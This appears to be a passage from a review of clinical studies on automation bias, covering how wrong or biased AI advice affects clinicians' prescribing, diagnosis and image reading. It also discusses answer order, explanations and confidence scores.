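Language models may add a further difficulty because they can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls a "fluency trap". According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, viewpoint and survey papers warn that fluent output encourages clinicians, especially less experienced ones, to accept it too early. These warnings are mostly opinion, and in the Columbia experiment a convincing explanation for wrong advice did not lower physicians' accuracy. The trials described below did not vary the wording while keeping the advice the same, so they cannot show how much fluency matters.

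### Verification complexity

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people did only one task, typically when the task involved diagnosis and the automation was hard to check. Researchers who study people and machines had mostly believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, as pilots do. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from healthcare, then rated how hard it was to check the automation in each task.

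The evidence is weaker than a reader might expect from the number of papers, because few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the automation than without it. Some of the errors may have been mistakes people would have made anyway.

### False and missing alerts in a prescribing experiment

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) did include a comparison without software. In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated prescribing system. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. An independent pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious.

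Each student worked through three scenarios with correct alerts, three with wrong alerts and three with the software switched off. In the scenarios with wrong alerts, the software warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check each one against the reference.

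An omission error meant prescribing the dangerous medicine. A commission error meant leaving out the safe medicine that the software had wrongly flagged.

| Software | Scenarios with an omission error | Scenarios with a commission error |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most omission errors. Missing alerts raised omission errors by 29 percentage points, and false alerts raised commission errors by 57. False alerts seem to have done more damage, but the students rarely left out a safe medicine when working alone, so they had more correct decisions to lose. As a share of the decisions they got right without the software, the net loss was about 56% for missing alerts and 61% for false ones.

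The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of missing and false alerts, because each scenario with wrong alerts contained one of each. A student who accepted the false alert may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking for another.

As a rough estimate from these figures, software that caught more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions would reduce the number students missed, if they always reacted as they did here. Most of the benefit arises because the students missed half of the dangerous prescriptions without the software. Experienced prescribers would probably miss fewer, so the software would have to be more accurate to help them.

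In 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, the students overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine, often because the patient was already taking it or because it treated the patient's condition.

### Whether the students checked

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used the system's records of when students opened the drug reference to study how they checked. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when the software was off. In scenarios where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it with the software off, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones.

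Each student worked under every condition, so this is good evidence that the software itself reduced checking. It is less clear how many errors the reduced checking caused. Students who did not look up the relevant medicine made more errors, but the researchers did not decide who looked it up, and more careful students may both check more and make fewer errors.

Of the students who opened the reference page for the wrongly flagged medicine, 46% still left the medicine out, although the page contradicted the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera describe this as "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open the right information without taking it in. Caution could also explain it, since a student who is unsure may feel safer leaving a medicine out. The system made that easier by requiring a reason to override an alert.

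Lyell and Coiera suggested that designers could limit automation bias by reducing cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. But another analysis of the prescribing experiment found that students who made omission errors experienced a lower cognitive load than those who did not. Both could be true if people avoid checks that look laborious and so put in less effort. In that case, designers should make the check easier, for example by showing the relevant line of the drug reference inside the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also recommend presenting only the relevant information when and where clinicians need it. The experiment did not test such a design.

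### Language-model advice with inserted errors

The prescribing software gave short warnings about single medicines. A language model can produce a diagnosis, reasons for it and recommended tests, so a physician has more to check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of errors in such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan.

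The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional diagnostic resources. The 22 physicians in the control group had the model's unaltered recommendations, which the researchers treated as error-free. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored each participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

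| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, including the three for which both groups had correct advice. If those three cases did not contribute to the gap, the physicians with altered advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. Physicians who read the wrong advice may have scored even lower, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the study had so few physicians and cases. The unadjusted difference was smaller, at 11.6 points.

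The trial, like Dratsch's mammography experiment, had no group without access to the advice, so it does not show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone.

The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone had taken it. The course clearly did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but physicians without it might have done worse. Sánchez accepted only peer-reviewed studies as evidence and included the trial in his review, so it has since passed peer review.

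### Accepting advice without fully trusting it

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested whether clinicians reject wrong advice if they trust it less than correct advice. The participants were 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation presented as an AI's, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers had used GPT-4 to draft the cases and recommendations, and had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

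On the same screen, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The average of the three answers was their trust score. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct, and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). Fifty decisions went unrecorded, mostly or entirely because of a 45-second limit in one version of the test, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Without them, the figures are 52% and 13%. Trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjustment for factors such as case difficulty.

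Participants therefore noticed something wrong with much of the bad advice, and this affected their decisions, since they accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and only 50% of the wrong ones. But they could trust a recommendation less without distrusting it. In the researchers' model, a typical nurse reading one of the easier cases would rate a correct recommendation about 4.8 and a wrong one about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. A nurse who accepts any recommendation she rates above 3.5 would accept both.

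There are other reasons why stated trust is a poor guide to what clinicians will do. A trust rating concerns only the advice, but a decision also depends on the alternatives. A nurse who doubts a diagnosis but has no better one may accept it anyway, particularly if it is hard to check. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may also accept a recommendation because it looks plausible or saves effort. Similarly, Gaube's radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower, but wrong advice still misled them.

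Choudhury and colleagues compared average trust with overall acceptance, but did not analyse whether participants who gave a particular wrong recommendation a low trust rating went on to reject it. Trust and behaviour could be much more closely linked in single decisions than the averages suggest, especially because one of the three trust questions asked how likely the participant was to act on the advice.

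Participants learned after every case whether the AI was right, but this feedback does not seem to have made them more likely to reject wrong advice. Both versions of the test began with four correct recommendations, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one. Over the whole test, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The later errors may have been more convincing, so this comparison is only suggestive.

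Küper's dermatologists were much harder to mislead. They abandoned only 14% of their correct answers after wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues point out that Küper studied specialists doing a task from their own field. The dermatologists had also committed to an answer before they saw the program's, whereas the nurses saw the recommendation together with the case and never recorded their own view, so some of the nurses who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it without the advice.

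The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often nurses accept wrong advice at work. Nobody independently verified the participants' credentials, no patient's care depended on their answers, and nurses do not usually make diagnoses of this kind alone. Participants could also only accept or reject the advice, while clinicians often respond to written advice in other ways. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which intensive-care clinicians accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting on it.

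### Newer models and real consultations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since run a trial with a later model, ChatGPT-5.1, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and again inserted errors into three of the recommendations. Physicians who also saw ratings of how accurate the advice was likely to be scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that physicians given no ratings accepted some errors they could have avoided. But both groups received the errors, so the trial does not show how much harm they did.

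Using a newer model also makes less difference to such a trial than it may seem, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The trials show how physicians respond to wrong advice, but not how often ChatGPT-5.1 or any later model gives wrong advice or what its mistakes look like.

The inserted errors were also probably far more frequent than a good model's would be. If scores are 28 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, a model that errs in 5% of cases lowers the average score by only 1.4 points compared with a model that never errs.

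But the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to catch than errors inserted for a study, because more of them should occur in cases that physicians find difficult too. Highly accurate automation also increases the rate of automation bias, according to research that Lyell and colleagues cite. A model can leave out an important diagnosis, and a fluent answer gives no sign that it is missing. Studies that replace one diagnosis with another do not test whether physicians notice such omissions.

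Real consultations differ from these trials in other ways. A physician can ask the model to justify its answer, which might expose the mistake or produce a more persuasive argument for it. She also decides which facts to give the model, and if she leaves out something important, it can give wrong advice that she has no reason to doubt.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. This randomised study came closer to practice by giving physicians suggestions during a simulated spoken consultation, while they were still gathering information. It too reports a sign of overreliance. Early suggestions could influence which questions the physician asks, an effect that written cases miss. If a wrong suggestion leads her to stop asking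 about a symptom, the evidence that would have exposed the error never enters the record.

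## Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

If an early AI suggestion can keep a physician from asking the right question, one remedy is to withhold it until she has formed her own view. A clinic can order the work in several ways, which differ in when the AI's output can influence her and how long the case takes.

### Four reading orders

Many systems show their output from the start, as an ECG machine does when it prints a diagnosis above the tracing. The clinician sees the case and the suggestion together, so anchoring can affect where she looks, how she interprets an ambiguous shadow and when she stops searching. This order adds no step, and it can save time if she lets the output guide her search.

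A clinic can have the clinician record an unaided answer before she sees the AI's, then let her revise it. The AI's answer cannot influence the one she has recorded, though she may search less carefully if she knows that help is coming, as Du-Crow's volunteers did in the eye-tracking experiment. When she revises, she may anchor on the AI's answer, or on her own when the AI's is better. This method takes the time of a full unaided reading plus a review of the AI's output.

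When the AI acts as a separate second reader, the clinician reads without seeing its output, and people look at the AI's result only if it differs from hers. ScreenTrustCAD used this order in breast screening. The AI's result can anchor readers only when they discuss a case that they know it has flagged. These discussions take extra time, and the clinic saves time only if the AI replaces a human reader.

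The AI can also sort cases before anyone reads them, so anchoring can begin before the clinician opens a case. If she knows that the AI gave a mammogram a low score, she may expect to find nothing. Hiding the score helps only partly, since she can often infer it from the case's place on her worklist. Sorting can save the most time because it can remove whole readings, as it did in MASAI, the Swedish screening trial. But removing readings also leaves fewer people to catch a cancer that the AI scored low.

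Clinics can combine AI-first and clinician-first workflows, as MASAI did. The most direct experiments compare showing clinicians the AI's output from the start with showing it after they have recorded their own answer.

### Committing to an answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI program estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw its output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before revealing the output, and could then revise them.

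| | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the program was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the program was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays on which the radiologists found the program useful | 36% | 17% |

The "clearest" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. They treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer for every finding, so that answer is most reliable for the clearest findings.

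The best evidence that the flag influenced the radiologists comes from findings close to the 60% cutoff. Findings that the program rated just below the cutoff should be nearly as likely to be real as those just above it, but only those above were flagged. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above, a jump of 28 percentage points. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. They had recorded nearly all of these answers before seeing any flag, so their jump probably reflects differences between the findings. The other 13 points of the 28-point jump are a rough estimate of the flag's influence.

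Answering first therefore seems to have weakened the program's influence, both when the program was right and when it was wrong. The differences in accuracy are not reliable on their own, because they compare only 11 people with eight and could be due to chance. They also don't all favor the same group. The radiologists who saw the AI from the start missed 11% of the clearest findings that the program had correctly flagged, while those who answered first missed 8%.

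The clinicians who answered first rarely changed their answers after seeing the program's. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that differed from the program's. Their final diagnoses were almost the same as their unaided ones, although the program was more accurate (94%) than either group. Küper's dermatologists, who also answered first, were nearly as reluctant to change their answers. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes mental effort, much as returning to work after an interruption does.

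The timing made little difference to how often radiologists reported findings that need immediate care. They reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the AI from the start and 65% when they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have examined the critical findings more carefully regardless of the AI. The group that saw the AI from the start also asked for a colleague's opinion more often when they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (22% against 9%). Disagreement with the AI can thus prompt a useful extra check.

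Radiologists who answered before the AI did not take measurably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but the radiologists varied so much in speed that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Those who answered first felt that the program slowed them down, and they rated it lower for speed (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2 in the other group).

The earlier arithmetic on beginners and experts also shows what is at stake in weakening the program's influence. If a clinician switches equally often to right and wrong answers, then:

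Change in accuracy = share of disagreements in which she switches × (AI's accuracy − her unaided accuracy)

In an invented example, a clinician is right in 80% of cases and an AI program is right in 90%. If she switches to the AI's answer in 40% of their disagreements, her accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If answering first halves her switching to 20%, it rises by only 2 points. If the AI were right in 70% of cases, answering first would instead cut her loss from 4 points to 2. If answering first only makes her less willing to switch, it is therefore a good choice when the AI is less accurate than she is and a poor one when it is more accurate. To reduce harm without losing help, answering first has to reduce only her switches to wrong answers.

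Experiments with laypeople have not settled whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, another in which it slightly improved overall performance, and a third that found no difference.

### Advice revealed in stages

People who commit to an answer first can still be swayed by wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. Each judged three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21. For every image, they first said whether it showed an abnormality, then saw a heat map of the areas an AI program had relied on and answered again. Finally, they saw the program's diagnosis for the whole examination, with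 its percentage confidence, and gave a last answer. The program was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| | Change in accuracy when the program was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Across individual answers, students' accuracy fell from 55% (81 of 146) to 49% (26 of 53) when the advice was wrong, a drop of about 6 points, and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by about 4. Students appear to have lost twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers when the results are averaged across examinations, but only a few people judged some of those examinations. The difference between the groups' accuracy was not statistically significant.

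The "before" and "after" figures are also not quite comparable, because the unaided answers concern single images and the final answers concern whole examinations, which had two or more images each. A fracture may show clearly in only one image, so participants might have improved simply by considering all the images together. That would inflate the gain from correct advice and hide some of the loss from wrong advice. The researchers asked participants for a judgement on the whole examination just before revealing the program's diagnosis, but left it out of the analysis.

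On their own, participants were right only about half the time, and over 40% of them took the test on a phone. People that unsure of their answers are probably easier to sway than radiologists at a proper workstation. The study also cannot show whether revealing the AI's output in stages reduced the harm, because no participants saw it from the start.

### First and second opinions from a language model

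Physicians seem more willing to revise when a language model gives the second opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers and the case into the system and revised. The system also produced a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised both.

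Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

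The score without AI was 75%. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, explains that this baseline comes from the first answers of physicians who then saw the model's opinion. Some of their 7-point improvement could therefore come from taking a second look at the case, because the trial had no group that took a second look without the model.

Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the model answered first and 688 seconds when it answered second, but the difference was not significant. Six physicians in the second group did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the second group averaged 723 seconds, so answering unaided first added about a minute and a half per case.

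The trial provides little evidence about automation bias because the researchers did not insert errors into the model's advice. Physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and did worse in 8%. Wrong advice may explain some of that 8%, but Everett and colleagues did not report how often the model was wrong in those cases.

The model's opinion was also not independent when it came second. Although the researchers had instructed the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases in which it had those answers. In 29 matched cases in which it had received no answers, its list included all three of the diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case 3% of the time. This may explain why the model helped less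 as a second opinion, since a list that repeats the physician's ideas offers her fewer new ones. The overlap is also misleading, because she may take it as confirmation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated how a clinician's list of possible diagnoses affects a model's own list, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models' performance rose by 20.4 points, partly because they copied from the list. No clinicians took part, so the simulations do not show how a model's repetition of a physician's own suggestions affects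 the physician's final decision.

A clinic can mostly avoid the problem by giving the model only the facts of the case, in a fresh conversation, and comparing its answer with the physician's afterwards. If the physician has to share her view, she can tell the model that she is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested such prompts on three models, and this helped all three.

### Whether the result stays on file, and whether a box marks it

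When clinicians see the AI's output from the start, small changes in how it appears may alter its influence. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, radiologists saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image and believed the verdicts came from different AI programs. The researchers had chosen the verdicts themselves, kept them the same across sessions and made 12 of them wrong.

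Before one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that they would be deleted. In the last session the results would again stay on file, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "Normal" (4 cases) | Unneeded scans recommended when it wrongly said "Abnormal" (8 cases) |
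|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led radiologists to miss more cancers and recommend more unneeded scans in every condition, and these increases were much larger than the differences between conditions. Radiologists recommended fewer unneeded scans when they believed the AI results would be deleted, a statistically significant difference. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists may find it riskier to disagree with the AI when there will be a record of the disagreement.

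The box had the opposite pattern. When the AI was wrong, the box significantly reduced missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7%, but not unneeded scans. It also helped radiologists detect more cancers when the AI correctly labelled an image abnormal.

It is odd that boxes would prevent these misses, since the images that the AI wrongly called normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save radiologists effort on the marked images and leave them more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times, so familiarity could also explain the improvement.

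The analysis also covered only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had doubted the cover story. With four cases each, they made 20 readings per session, so the drop in missed cancers amounts to two or three readings. Keeping the results on file may have a stronger effect in a hospital, where a radiologist has a real patient and a possible lawsuit to think about.

### Whether any order blocks only the wrong advice

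No experiment has clearly shown that either order reduces errors when the AI is wrong and keeps the full gain when it is right. Fogliato's radiologists made fewer errors under wrong advice when they answered first, but they also gained less from right advice. In the language-model trial, clinicians who answered first did worse on diagnoses and next steps, but the trial planted no errors in the AI's advice, so it could not measure whether answering first helps when the AI is wrong.

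Keeping the AI as a separate reader is the most promising arrangement for reducing omission errors, because the AI's failure to flag a cancer cannot make the radiologist less watchful. ScreenTrustCAD's results also favour this arrangement. But the clinic needs enough staff for full unaided readings and joint discussions, and the arrangement does less to reduce commission errors, because the AI's false alarms still come up in the discussion.

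Another proposal shows the AI's output from the start but makes it harder to reject. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who disagrees with a confident program about a critical finding could write down her reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion. This would probably lead her to accept some correct advice she would otherwise ignore, but it could also make her more likely to accept wrong advice, because agreeing would be less work. Designers can instead make the AI's answer harder to get, by showing it only on request or after a deliberate delay. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures reduced reliance on the AI but took more time, and they warn that the measures also make people less willing to work with it.

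Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave a program's estimate more weight when they had only ten seconds. An output that appears from the start may therefore have more influence in a busy clinic than in an unhurried experiment.

For now, the best order depends on what the clinic knows about its AI's accuracy. If tests on its own patients show that the program is clearly more accurate than its clinicians, showing the output from the start will probably help more patients than it harms. If the program is new or has just been updated, it is safer for clinicians to record their own answers before they see the output. The clinic can then also track how often clinicians and the program disagree, and a sudden rise could be the first sign that the program has become less accurate.

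## Whether explanations and confidence scores help clinicians spot wrong advice

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's output seems to weaken the influence of both right and wrong advice. Explanations could help them tell the two apart, because they can reject an answer if the reasoning behind it is bad and accept it with less doubt if the reasoning is good.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example of a prediction based on a bad reason. In a program that predicted deaths in intensive care, a priest's visit was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. If visiting habits changed, the program could misjudge patients' chances, and their doctors might act too slowly or treat them unnecessarily.

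Researchers found this flaw by examining the program as a whole, but a doctor at the bedside sees one prediction at a time, which makes a flaw harder to recognise. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the features that contribute most to correct predictions may also contribute most to incorrect ones. For example, a program might list "aged 82, fever, cough" as its reasons for suspecting pneumonia both in a patient who has it and in one who does not. Explanations may therefore help developers find flaws in a program even if they do not help clinicians spot its wrong answers.

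### The kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the program's answer. Boxes and arrows mark those parts more simply. Other programs show similar past cases with known diagnoses, or list the features behind the answer. Leroy's autism software shows these features by underlining sentences in a child's notes. Language models can write out their reasons in prose. A probability indicates how likely the answer is to be right, but doesn't explain why.

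Images are the most common form of explanation, at least for skin cancer. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers and text explanations using terms familiar to dermatologists in eight. Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which justify a single answer, from global explanations, which describe how the program generally reaches its answers.

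### Heat maps on a deliberately biased model

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The trial tested whether heat maps would help 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants notice when a model was wrong. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly fail to supply enough oxygen. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

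Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, then six with an AI model's ratings of the three conditions. For three of the six, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and for the other three, from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the ratings and 231 saw the ratings alone. The explanations were heat maps on the patient's chest X-ray.

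| AI output | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, a difference that chance could easily produce (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore rules out a full recovery but not a partial one, since the upper end of the interval is more than half of the loss.

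In principle, the maps revealed the flaw. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. But to use this, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay on bone, even though a highlighted rib can look like highlighted lung because the ribs cross the lungs on a chest X-ray. She then had to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age and decide to ignore its rating. Jabbour makes a similar point, that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

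A heat map shows where the program found something important, but the clinician has to supply the reason. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the "interpretability gap" in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. If the clinician finds a suspicious feature in the coloured area, she will assume that the program relied on it, though it may have relied on a ruler or pen mark in the same place. Her own guess then seems to confirm the program's answer.

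Even a clinician who reads the heat map correctly learns only that the model's reason is bad, not whether its diagnosis is wrong. An 85-year-old with breathing trouble may well have pneumonia, whatever the model's reason for its rating. The clinician still has to diagnose the patient, and has already seen that rating.

### Boxes, arrows and textbook images

Another randomised experiment compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations put boxes around the areas that supported the diagnosis, and global explanations set the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the same disease. The 220 participants were American physicians, mostly trainees, and 132 were radiologists. They examined each of eight X-rays, then saw a diagnosis that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made two of the eight diagnoses wrong.

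| Advice | Physicians correct with boxes | Physicians correct with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians accept correct advice but made no clear difference when the advice was wrong. Their advantage over an example image was greatest for two conditions that are easy to miss but that a reader can often confirm by looking in the right place. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, 97% of physicians were correct with boxes and 80% with an example image. For a rib fracture, 64% were correct with boxes and 46% with an example image.

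Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with boxes, even when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification. Faster agreement with correct advice could equally mean that the boxes made checking quicker, but faster agreement with wrong advice, with no gain in accuracy, suggests that physicians were not checking. The kind of explanation did not significantly change how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, so they did not seem to notice the boxes' influence.

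Everyone in this experiment saw advice with an explanation, so it shows only which kind of explanation works better. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared advice with and without explanations in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 223 physicians the same eight X-rays, some with arrows pointing to the abnormality and some without. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians. Among radiologists the gain was 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. Arrows had little effect on either group's confidence in their diagnoses, though the non-radiologists rated advice with arrows slightly higher in quality.

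But all the advice in this experiment was correct, so physicians counted as accurate whenever they agreed with it. The arrows would have produced the same result whether they helped physicians see the abnormality or only made them more likely to defer to the advice. Gaube and colleagues chose correct advice to test an ideal case, and they call for studies of explanations that accompany wrong advice.

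### More confidence and trust, but little more accuracy

Chanda and colleagues tried to make AI diagnoses easier to interpret by explaining them in dermatologists' own terms. Their program looks for features that dermatologists associate with melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole. If it detects at least two, it classifies the lesion as a melanoma. It then names the features and outlines them on the image.

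In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with a program's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and reasons. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 66.2% to 72.3%, then to 73.2%. The diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain from the reasons could be due to chance.

The reasons had a much larger effect on how clinicians felt. Compared with the round that showed only the program's diagnosis, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by an average of 12% and their trust in the program by 18%. Everyone saw the reasons in the last round, so some of the increase may have come from growing familiarity. Greater trust was partly justified, because the program's balanced accuracy was 81%, well above theirs. But they also agreed with more of its mistakes when they saw reasons (67.9%) than when they didn't (63.0%). That difference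 was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that reasons helped clinicians catch errors.

A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system. This suggests a modest benefit, smaller than the 6 points clinicians gained from the diagnosis alone in the earlier study. An average gain doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice.

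Results across medicine are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that performance got worse. Explanations also sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it, though some of the decreases were desirable because the advice was wrong. But lower trust does not guarantee that clinicians will reject wrong advice, as Choudhury's study of nurses showed.

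Many studies measure only clinicians' trust in the AI. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four of the seven studies of medical imaging found that explanations raised trust. This is weak evidence of safety, because trust that rises equally for right and wrong answers doesn't help clinicians tell them apart.

### What a confidence score can and cannot do

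A confidence score could direct a clinician's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, but only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the program is right. For example, 80 in 100 of the answers that a calibrated program labels "80%" are correct.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays and shows 95% confidence on 700 of them and 65% on the other 300. If it is calibrated, it is right on 665 of the first group and 195 of the second. It makes 140 errors, 105 of them in the low-confidence group. A radiologist who double-checks only that group will examine three-quarters of the errors.

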